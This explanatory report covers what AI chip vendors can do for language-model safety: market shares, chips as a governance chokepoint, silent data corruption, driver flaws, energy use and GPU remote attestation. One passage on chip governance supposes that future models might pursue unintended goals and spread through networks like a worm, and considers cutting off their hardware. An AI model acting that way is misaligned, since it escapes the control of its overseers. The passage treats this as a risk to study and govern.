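# Hardware vendors and the safety of large language models

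## What do hardware vendors supply, and which risks can they affect?

Artificial intelligence (AI) hardware vendors design and sell the chips that AI models run on, or the servers around those chips. The largest is Nvidia, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei design rival chips. A vendor does not write a chatbot's answers and usually never sees them. But the largest models need thousands of chips, and few companies can make the chips, so governments and researchers have begun to ask what vendors could do to make the models safer.

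### Models, weights and chips

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, both run on such models. The model calculates the probabilities using billions of stored numbers, called *weights*, which are set during *training*. The developer's computers go through trillions of tokens of text, compare the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Further training on good answers and human ratings turns the model into an assistant. Running the finished model is called *inference*. Many models now work as *agents*, with software that lets them run programs, browse the web or send messages over many steps.

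Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition, and most of it can happen at once. An ordinary processor works largely in sequence, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does a huge number of calculations in parallel. *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes how Nvidia came to profit from this parallelism. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia GPUs, and it won the field's main contest by a wide margin. *Accelerator* is the general word for GPUs and other chips that do the same kind of parallel arithmetic, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

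Training a large language model takes a data centre full of chips, but a copy of the finished model can fit on one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, one H100 would take nearly 240 years to train the model, and 10,000 would take about nine days. At one byte per weight, the trained model fills 100 gigabytes, which fits in the 141 gigabytes of memory on a single H200, the H100's successor. Anyone who obtains the file can therefore run the model without a data centre.

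### From designer to deployer

Nvidia designs Blackwell GPUs, the generation that made up most of its AI chip sales by mid-2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese *foundry* (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), manufactures them using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro typically fits 72 of the GPUs into a rack, which sells for roughly $3 million. A cloud operator such as Oracle installs the rack and rents it to a model developer such as OpenAI, which uses it to train or serve a model. A company that uses the model in its own business, such as an insurer in its claims department, is called a *deployer*.

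| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its own circuits and secret keys; its orders | Chip functions, firmware, drivers |
| Foundry | The chip's layout and the number of wafers | Whether to make the chip, and how many |
| Server builder | Serial numbers, first buyer, delivery address | The server's own firmware; who gets the next machine |
| Cloud operator | The customer's account, chips in use, hours, power draw, network traffic | Access, at any moment |
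| Model developer | Training data, weights, test results | The model's behaviour and its release |
| Deployer | Its users, their questions, the tools it has connected | Instructions, tools, human checks |

The companies at the top of the table have the most control over how a chip works, but those further down know more about what it is doing. Nvidia, for example, knows every circuit in a Blackwell GPU but does not normally know whether that GPU is training a model or idling.

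According to the research group Epoch AI, Google sets the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Most TPUs have gone into Google's own data centres, where Google trains its Gemini models and rents capacity to others. Google can therefore see what a cloud operator sees, which Nvidia mostly cannot. It loses that visibility when it sells TPUs for use in other companies' buildings, as it has now begun to do.

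### The vendor's five powers

A vendor's most fundamental power is deciding which circuits a chip contains, including any that encrypt memory or hold a secret key used to verify the chip's identity. Software can't add these circuits later. New designs spread quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held and every vendor put a new safety function into every chip from today, about 70 per cent of capacity would have it after one year. The other 30 per cent would be older chips that still worked and would appeal to anyone who wanted to avoid the function.

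Vendors also supply firmware and drivers. Firmware is low-level software that starts the device and controls its functions. A driver is the program a computer's operating system uses to send work to the device. The vendor can rewrite both after the sale, but the owner has to install the update.

Hardware vendors supply developer software, which programmers use to write code for the vendors' chips. Nvidia released its CUDA platform in 2006, and by 2023, Dally testified, it had over three hundred code libraries and more than four million developers. Developers' habit of using CUDA is a large part of Nvidia's hold on the market. Nvidia can also distribute safety tools to these developers, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but they can use the chips without them.

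Vendors' terms of sale determine who may buy chips and on what conditions. *Computational Power and AI*, by Vipra and Myers West, reports that in 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed selling chips only to firms that can demonstrate safe and ethical use. Such a contract would bind the first buyer but have much less effect on anyone who buys the chip third-hand.

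Vendors also provide support after the sale, through security fixes, spare parts and engineers on the telephone. Withdrawing this support would hurt the owner of a large cluster within months, but the chips can still run without it.

### Which risks those powers reach

A vendor has the most influence over faults and energy use. It designs the circuits that can return a wrong result, and it determines how many operations the chip performs per unit of electricity. Its influence is limited because the operator chooses the site and the power supply, and because a data centre uses more power than its chips alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips.

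Preventing the theft of weights and diversion (the movement of lawfully sold chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them) depends partly on vendors and partly on others. A vendor can build a chip that keeps the weights encrypted while it works on them, which protects them from a thief with access to the machine but not from one who has an employee's password. The vendor also controls the first sale of its chips and can make them easier to trace, but resellers and shell companies handle the later sales that divert them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 despite US export rules.

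Misuse is harder for a vendor to affect. An accelerator does the same matrix multiplications whether a user asks a model for a sonnet or for help breaking into a hospital's network. Unlike the developer and the deployer, the vendor cannot read the request. Its direct means are more or less limited to turning away customers it knows to be dangerous and offering filtering software.

The risk from agents that act outside their instructions is more contested. Dally told the senators that uncontrollable AI was science fiction, because a model "can only affect what its outputs are connected to". This was more reassuring in 2023, when most chatbots' outputs went to a screen, than in 2026, when an agent may be connected to a company's code, email and payment system. Dally's principle still implies that the deployer has the most control, because it makes those connections. By contrast, *Computing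 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that future models might pursue unintended goals on their own and spread through networks like a computer worm. If that is right, hardware matters more, since isolating a machine or cutting off its access to chips does not depend on the model's cooperation. The operator could take these steps sooner than the vendor.

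Hardware vendors can barely affect some risks. A model that marks down job applicants with foreign names learned to do so from its training text or from people's ratings of its answers, and a chip maker sees neither the text nor the ratings. The same is true of invented facts and bad medical advice. Nvidia also trains and releases its own models, but it controls those as a developer rather than as a hardware vendor.

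### Who makes the chips in 2026

Published figures for Nvidia's market share range from about 60 to about 90 per cent, mostly because they use different units. Epoch AI measures computing power. It divides each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and adds up the results as "H100-equivalents". By this measure, Nvidia held a little over 60 per cent of the world's total in estimates from January 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still gave about three-fifths in November. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives about 90 per cent of the accelerator market without defining the market. That figure probably leaves out chips that Google and Amazon build for themselves, and it may well be measured in dollars. Measuring in dollars gives Nvidia a larger share because its chips cost more for the same computing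 power. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid a little over $4,000 for a v6e TPU with 93 per cent of an H100's peak rate, while an H100 sold for about $25,000.

For safety the count of computing power is the more useful one, because a function in Nvidia's chips protects nothing that runs on TPU. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

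| Vendor | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google's TPU business has grown quickly since. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU shipments reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the quarter before. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in late October OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them. He also reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to TPUs. OpenAI also has its own chip, which Broadcom had started shipping by September, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

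Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, does not accept that this is a trend. He attributed all the growth of TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to one customer, Anthropic, in an interview covered by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026). OpenAI had announced its plan to buy TPUs by the time that article appeared, so "all" is hard to defend. But he has a point about the pace of the trend. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance spreading from training into inference, where rivals had hoped to enter the market. 财联社 notes that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products.

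In China, a separate market, the ranking also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million accelerator cards there in 2025 and Huawei about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Yet Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power. These findings can both be true because the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia made for China under US export rules, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.77. These ratios are based on rated speeds, and real performance may differ.

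### Are chips a chokepoint?

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen that included OpenAI staff, made the best-known case for governing AI through chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which is hard to restrict because it can be copied at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government failed to restrict even one encryption algorithm. They argued that chips differ in four ways. Chips are *detectable*, because large-scale AI needs thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. They are *excludable*, because a person can be kept from using a physical object. They are *quantifiable*, because they can be counted and their speed measured. Their supply chain is also *concentrated*. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of data-centre GPU design at the time, TSMC made most advanced AI chips, and ASML was the only seller of the crucial machines used to make them.

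Five months earlier Dally had told the Senate that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a 'chokepoint' to AI development". He said that algorithms were public, that software crossed borders at the press of a button, and that American chips might be the most efficient or the easiest to use but were not the only viable ones. Nvidia had a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells more chips where governments restrict fewer. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, since Dally denied that any single company or country has control, while Sastry and colleagues were writing about what governments and companies could do together with the whole chain.

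In 2026, AI data centres are easy to detect, but it is much harder to tell what happens inside them. OpenAI's computing capacity had reached 1.9 gigawatts by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, and a load that large can't be hidden from the power company. Tracing a model back to its chips is harder. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation and code of nearly 4,000 of the most downloaded open models. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them, and no sign of any chip for more than 40 per cent.

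Nvidia knows exactly how many H100s it shipped, but outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. A regulator who wanted the exact number would need the vendor to provide it.

Excludability, the ability to keep others from using a chip, depends on who has it. Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote that whoever possesses a chip can shut others out by disconnecting it from the network or the power. Before the sale that is the vendor, and afterwards it is usually a cloud operator. Exclusion has limited Chinese companies' computing power. Epoch AI put their share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Exclusion has not kept China from building strong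 models. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips and serves it on Huawei's. Huang has argued, in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), that shutting Nvidia out of China pushes Chinese firms to build their own complete set of technology and then export it. He has billions of dollars at stake in the argument, and it is hard to know how much of that effort would have happened anyway.

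Chip design is less concentrated than in 2024, but the alternatives to Nvidia's chips often come from the same foundry, TSMC. It also makes Google's TPU v7, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the share of the world's AI computing power held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

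So Dally was right about companies, and this is clearer now than when he spoke, because a rule that existed only in Nvidia's chips would not cover about two-fifths of the world's AI computing power. His argument about nations was weaker, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 97 per cent of the computing power in the Voronoi count, and all four are under US jurisdiction.

The harder limit, which Sastry and colleagues conceded, is that control over chips works best on large training runs and worst on small-scale use of existing models, because individual copies need little computing power and are very hard to find. If the 100-gigabyte model in the earlier example leaked, no later decision by Nvidia, TSMC or the US government about new chips would stop it from running on an H200 that somebody already owns.

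## Which harms begin in the hardware itself?

Hardware vendors are most clearly responsible for harms that come from their own products. A chip can calculate wrongly, a driver can have a security hole, and every operation uses electricity. Customers can reduce these problems but can't redesign the chip.

### When a chip miscalculates

Most broken chips are easy to notice because the program crashes or the machine stops. In *silent data corruption*, the chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, and the software keeps using it. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a machine that sometimes calculated a file's size as zero. The decompression software skipped those files, so they were missing from the database.

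A cosmic ray or a dip in voltage can flip a bit once, which engineers call a *soft error*. A defect in the silicon is worse because it keeps producing errors, often only at certain temperatures, voltages or input values. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) traces many of these errors to hidden defects and ageing circuits that malfunction under heavy load, which training a large model sustains for weeks. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, whereas the industry had once reduced soft errors to one per million.

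Error-correcting memory deals with part of the problem by storing a few check bits with each block of data. These typically let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines the GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, where engineers watch for the rare double-bit errors so that they can replace faulty chips in time. But check bits protect a number only while it is stored, so they don't detect calculation errors, such as a faulty multiplier computing 2 × 3 as 7.

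Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, simulated faults of this kind in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They reduced the circuit design of a production data-centre GPU to two processing blocks, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. They repeated this for many points. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, and 28,000 ended in a hang or an error that the chip detected.

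A software check that needs little computation is to look for results that aren't ordinary numbers, such as infinity. Only 1.01 per cent of the corrupted values were of this kind. About half were zeros, and the rest were plausible wrong numbers. One fault can corrupt many values, so the check would probably catch more than 1 per cent of faulty chips, but it would still miss many. Doing every calculation twice on separate hardware and comparing the results is more reliable, but it doubles the computation.

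### Why bad chips leave the factory

In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues at Google (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently, which matches Meta's figure.

The reasons are partly economic. Manufacturers often consider more than several minutes of testing per chip impractical, but tests that run realistic software can take hours. Other chips work when they leave the factory but degrade long before the end of their expected life.

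Operators therefore find most of the defects themselves. On one widely used Google server platform, a few days of testing before the machines went into service found 12 per cent of the defective ones. Later tests found another 29 per cent, and analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49 per cent. Checks that users had built into their own software found the remaining 10 per cent. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work.

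Vendors learn less from these discoveries than they could. Google sends back fewer than a tenth of the defective chips for detailed analysis. The vendors could not reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of those, partly because they often can't run the customer's full software. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption*, Sankar Gurumurthy, a director of silicon design engineering at AMD, says that better screening might eventually solve the problem, "but we are not there yet". Until then, he expects chips to need protection in their architecture too.

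At Google's rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 100 that corrupt data silently. Known defective accelerators at Google produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. Together, 100 of them would produce a wrong output about every 11 hours until someone found and removed them.

### How often a training run breaks down

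Visible failures are far more common. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, its 2024 model, on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Its text attributes 58.7 per cent of them to GPUs, but the GPU counts in its table add up to 268, or 64 per cent. The table gives the wrong percentage for the largest group, "faulty GPU".

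The mean time between failures for a single chip is the total running time of all the chips divided by the number of failures:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days ÷ 268 failures ≈ 3,300 days, or about nine years.

If each GPU fails once every nine years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a GPU failure every 48 minutes. Including network faults, software bugs and all other causes, the rate rises to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, or one every 30 minutes across the cluster.

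In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, with eight GPUs to a server. At the lower rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but they put the actual figure at 18 minutes. The larger cluster, which spans several buildings, may have more ways to fail than its number of chips suggests.

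These failures waste a lot of computing time because large training runs usually work in lockstep. If one GPU stops, all of them must go back to the last saved copy of the model. With 100,000 GPUs, the restart took up to ten minutes, which left eight minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 per cent. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the others can continue while one recovers. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80 per cent. The customer made this fix in software, although more reliable chips would have reduced the need for it.

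Silent corruption accounted for only six of the 419 interruptions to Llama 3's training. In the later job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions, or 5.5 per cent, came from silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-weight model had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs behind a similar error.

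### What silent corruption does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real faulty machines instead of simulated ones. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and order of operations. Healthy servers gave identical results in this set-up, so any difference within a pair came from corruption.

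Error rates varied widely among the faulty servers. In a test of one part of the model, the worst server got nearly 3 per cent of the values wrong, while three servers made no errors. Errors also came in bursts. They had only a small effect on the *gradient*, the list of adjustments that a training step makes to the weights. Even on the worst server, the error was at most 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size.

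Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate by training a model from scratch on faulty and healthy servers. The weights drifted apart, but the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, was nearly identical, so an engineer watching it would not have noticed the problem.

They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's, and the models' answers differed no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where Mistral 7B had scored 56 per cent before fine-tuning and the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent.

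So silent corruption usually produces a slightly different model, and occasionally a ruined one that any test would reveal. Damage that the developer's tests don't cover would be more worrying. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on questions, but did not test whether a model still refused dangerous requests. Their design exaggerates some effects because each model trained entirely on a faulty server, whereas one bad server in a large run contributes only a small share of each gradient. It may understate others because the models were small and the runs short. Ma and colleagues suspected that loss spikes might appear in longer runs.

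Ma and colleagues tried to detect errors with checksums on the matrix multiplications, but found this unreliable. They suggested repeating part of the work on a spare group of chips and comparing the gradients. Later methods try to avoid so much repetition:

- Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for updates that seem harmful and recompute only the latest training step. They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.
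- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, a collaboration between Zhejiang University and Huawei, found that errors do the most lasting damage in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to. They repeat those calculations and monitor the rest more cheaply. Training takes 1.65 to 6.76 per cent longer.

An overhead of a few per cent is much easier to accept than one of 100 per cent. Neither method has yet been shown to work on models hundreds of times larger.

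### Faults while a model is answering

Meta warns that hardware errors during inference can affect thousands of users, and that corrupted outputs can get past rules on privacy or integrity.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in an Nvidia A100 while it ran six small models. On average, a single flip disturbed 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight flips disturbed 85.6 per cent. Most of the disturbed runs crashed, which at least alerts the operator. Silent errors were much rarer and came mostly from flips that drastically changed a number's size. One flip changed roughly 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

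Users may have trouble recognising the silent errors. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, then gave the models mathematics and programming problems. The models produced gibberish at high error rates, but at low rates most of the corrupted answers were fluent and had broken logic, such as contradictions or wrong derivations.

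Data centres are at the low end of that range. Wen and colleagues cite error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for error-corrected memory. A model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so a copy in such memory would have between 0.13 and 1.3 wrong bits on average. Chai and colleagues found that most single flips do no harm. Those that do may cause mistakes that look just like the ones models make on sound hardware. Neither experiment measured how many of a chatbot's everyday errors start in the chip.

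### Flaws in drivers and firmware

A vendor can fix its software after a sale, but it can't repair a defect in the silicon. On 30 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 114 security flaws and released updates to fix them. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese report, says 98 were in the GPU display driver, including parts of its firmware. Attackers who exploited them might be able to run their own code, gain extra privileges, read or alter data, or make the machine stop working. On a server that runs a language model, that data could include the weights and users' conversations.

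The other 16 flaws were in Nvidia's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that the worst of them was in the program that manages this sharing on Linux and scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity. A cloud operator may put different customers on the same GPU, so a flaw in that program could affect unrelated customers. Owners can remove the flaws by installing new versions, such as driver 615.71.09 for Linux.

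Only Nvidia can issue official firmware for its chips, so it has a duty to fix such flaws as well as disclose them. Disclosure alone would help attackers as much as owners. Operators have a reason to delay installing the fix, though, because updates can interrupt training. *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches and driver updates among the causes of interruptions. During the Llama 3 run, maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades caused at least one interruption a day. A vendor could shorten the delay by designing updates that don't require a restart.

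The duty also has to last as long as people use the chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to provide security updates for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips until 2028, though it has otherwise stopped improving their drivers. Maxwell dates from 2014, so this is a long commitment for consumer electronics. After 2028, a Volta chip will still be able to run a small language model, but its owner may have no fix for a newly found flaw.

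### Does better hardware save energy?

Each generation of chips does more work for the same electricity. The table uses Nvidia's own ratings, which describe peak speed and power rather than performance on real work.

| Chip | Launched | Rated power | Eight-bit operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 400 watts | 0.62 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 watts | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² |
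| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 watts | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹² |

The energy efficiency of Nvidia's chips rose about 2.9-fold in four years, or 1.3-fold a year. But each new chip draws more power than the one before, and customers buy far more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the whole stock of chips improves at Nvidia's pace and operators run it as heavily as before, electricity use grows about 2.5-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.3).

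Total energy use can also rise for a single task, even when the hardware becomes more efficient. Moving from an H100 to a B200 cuts the energy per operation by 37 per cent. If a company also replaces a chatbot with an agent that generates ten times as many tokens, its total energy use rises more than sixfold. Economists call it a *rebound effect* when efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it. Not all the growth in AI is rebound, since people also use models more as the models become more capable.

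Electricity demand is already large. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would use nearly 17 terawatt-hours in a year at full load. Sudden changes in demand also matter to the grid. During the Llama 3 training run, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts at once when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or restarted together.

Making chips produces emissions that ratings of operations per joule leave out. An operator who replaces working chips early to save electricity has to weigh the savings against the emissions from making the new ones.

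Dally gave the Senate a more optimistic account in 2023. He granted that training takes a lot of energy, but said that "once trained, running AI models saves energy". As an example, he said AI can simulate weather, climate and the flow of fluids up to 100,000 times more efficiently than conventional methods. This saves energy if the AI model replaces a conventional simulation and people don't respond by running vastly more simulations. But the example doesn't show that running a chatbot saves energy.

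The model with 100 billion weights from the earlier example is a better test case for language models. Training it would take 240 H100-years, or about 1.5 gigawatt-hours at the chip's rated power and about 3 gigawatt-hours with the rest of the data centre included. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training takes per token. At equal efficiency, the model would therefore have to generate 30 trillion tokens to use as much energy in service as in training. If 100 million people each asked for 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 300 days. In practice it would probably take less time, because chips generating text often sit idle until data arrives from memory and so do less work per joule.

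Running a language model therefore saves energy only when it replaces something that would have used more. An answer that spares someone a car journey might do so. Most chatbot requests don't replace anything that uses that much energy, and Dally offered no evidence that they do.

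## How can a chip prove what it is running?

Suppose a developer wants to run the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier examples on a server rented from a cloud operator. The developer can encrypt the model file in transit and on disk, but the GPU needs the weights in readable form to run the model. On an ordinary server, the operator can then read the weights, along with users' questions and the model's answers (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

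*Confidential computing* keeps decrypted data inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. But a remote developer can't see whether the server has such an area or what software is in it. *Remote attestation* gives the developer evidence of both. The chip signs a report of its identity and the software it has loaded, and the developer sends the decryption key only after verifying the report.

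### From the factory to the decryption key

The evidence depends on a secret key put in the GPU at manufacture. Nvidia has published little about the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents and from the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100. The manufacturer burns a different key into each chip's fuses, and only one small security processor on the chip can use it. This protected part is the chip's *root of trust*, because all its later security checks depend on it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but nobody can use it to forge them. Nvidia's certificates confirm that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. The chip signs its reports with a second key, which it derives from the key in its fuses.

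When the server starts, its chips *measure* each important piece of software before running it. They calculate a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same one. Many systems then combine the fingerprints into one running value:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next piece)

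Software that loads later can add to this value but can't undo what is already in it, so a malicious program changes the value before it can hide. In the example, the GPU measures its own firmware. The CPU measures the *virtual machine* the developer prepared, which is a complete operating system and its programs, running in isolation on the operator's computer.

The developer's checking program, the *verifier*, now sends the server a new random number, called a *nonce*. Each chip, the CPU and the GPU, puts the nonce and its own measurements into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, the operator could save a good report on Monday, load altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

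The verifier checks that the signatures trace back to the chips' vendors, that the vendors haven't revoked the certificates, and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with *reference values*, the hashes that approved software should have. Nvidia publishes these for each version of its drivers and firmware, and a wiki page from the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how to download them. The developer supplies the reference value for its own virtual machine. The results also include the driver and firmware versions, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, so the developer can refuse a server that lacks the latest security fixes.

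If everything matches, a key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts taking requests. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the operator sets up and launches the machine but never receives the key. If the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off, the server doesn't send the key, and the 100 gigabytes of weights stay encrypted.

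### Joining the CPU to the GPU

A GPU can't protect the model by itself, because a CPU loads the program and passes data to the GPU. Nvidia's system therefore works with a *confidential virtual machine* on the CPU. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In both, the CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never gets. Nvidia protects the GPU's memory with a firewall that blocks outside access, but doesn't encrypt the data there, so calculations run at almost full speed (Yin and Wang, 2026, *The Serialized Bridge*).

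The connection between the CPU and the GPU is the weak point, because the operator could tap it. When the GPU starts, it and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. Neither chip can open its private memory to the other, so the CPU puts encrypted data in a shared staging area, called a *bounce buffer*, and the GPU collects the data and decrypts it internally.

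Models too large for one GPU also need protection on the links between GPUs. On H100 servers, an operator had to give one customer the whole group of linked GPUs. On a server with eight B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, the operator can divide the GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

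Larger systems also have more parts to attest. Yin and Wang found that a customer on a B300 server could verify the CPU and the GPUs but not the operator's program that configures the switches between them. Nvidia has since added attestation to its sixth-generation switch chip, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. This may narrow the gap, although the program that configures the switches does not run on that chip.

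### How much speed does protection cost?

Asad and Grunseid tested the B200, and Yin and Wang tested the B300. Both teams compared the same work with protection on and off. The losses in the table are in tokens per second.

| Chips | Model | Work | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B (8 billion weights) | Generating text with standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) | Generating text with patched software | 1.2% median, 6.5% at worst |
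| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | Generating long answers, tuned set-up | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | Generating long answers, tuned set-up | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion | Training | 10–13% |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B (about 120 billion) | Answering requests at a fixed, low rate | 1.1% |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion) | Generating text under heavy load, default settings | 13% |
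| B300 | Gemma-4-26B (26 billion) | Generating text under heavy load, default settings | 28% |

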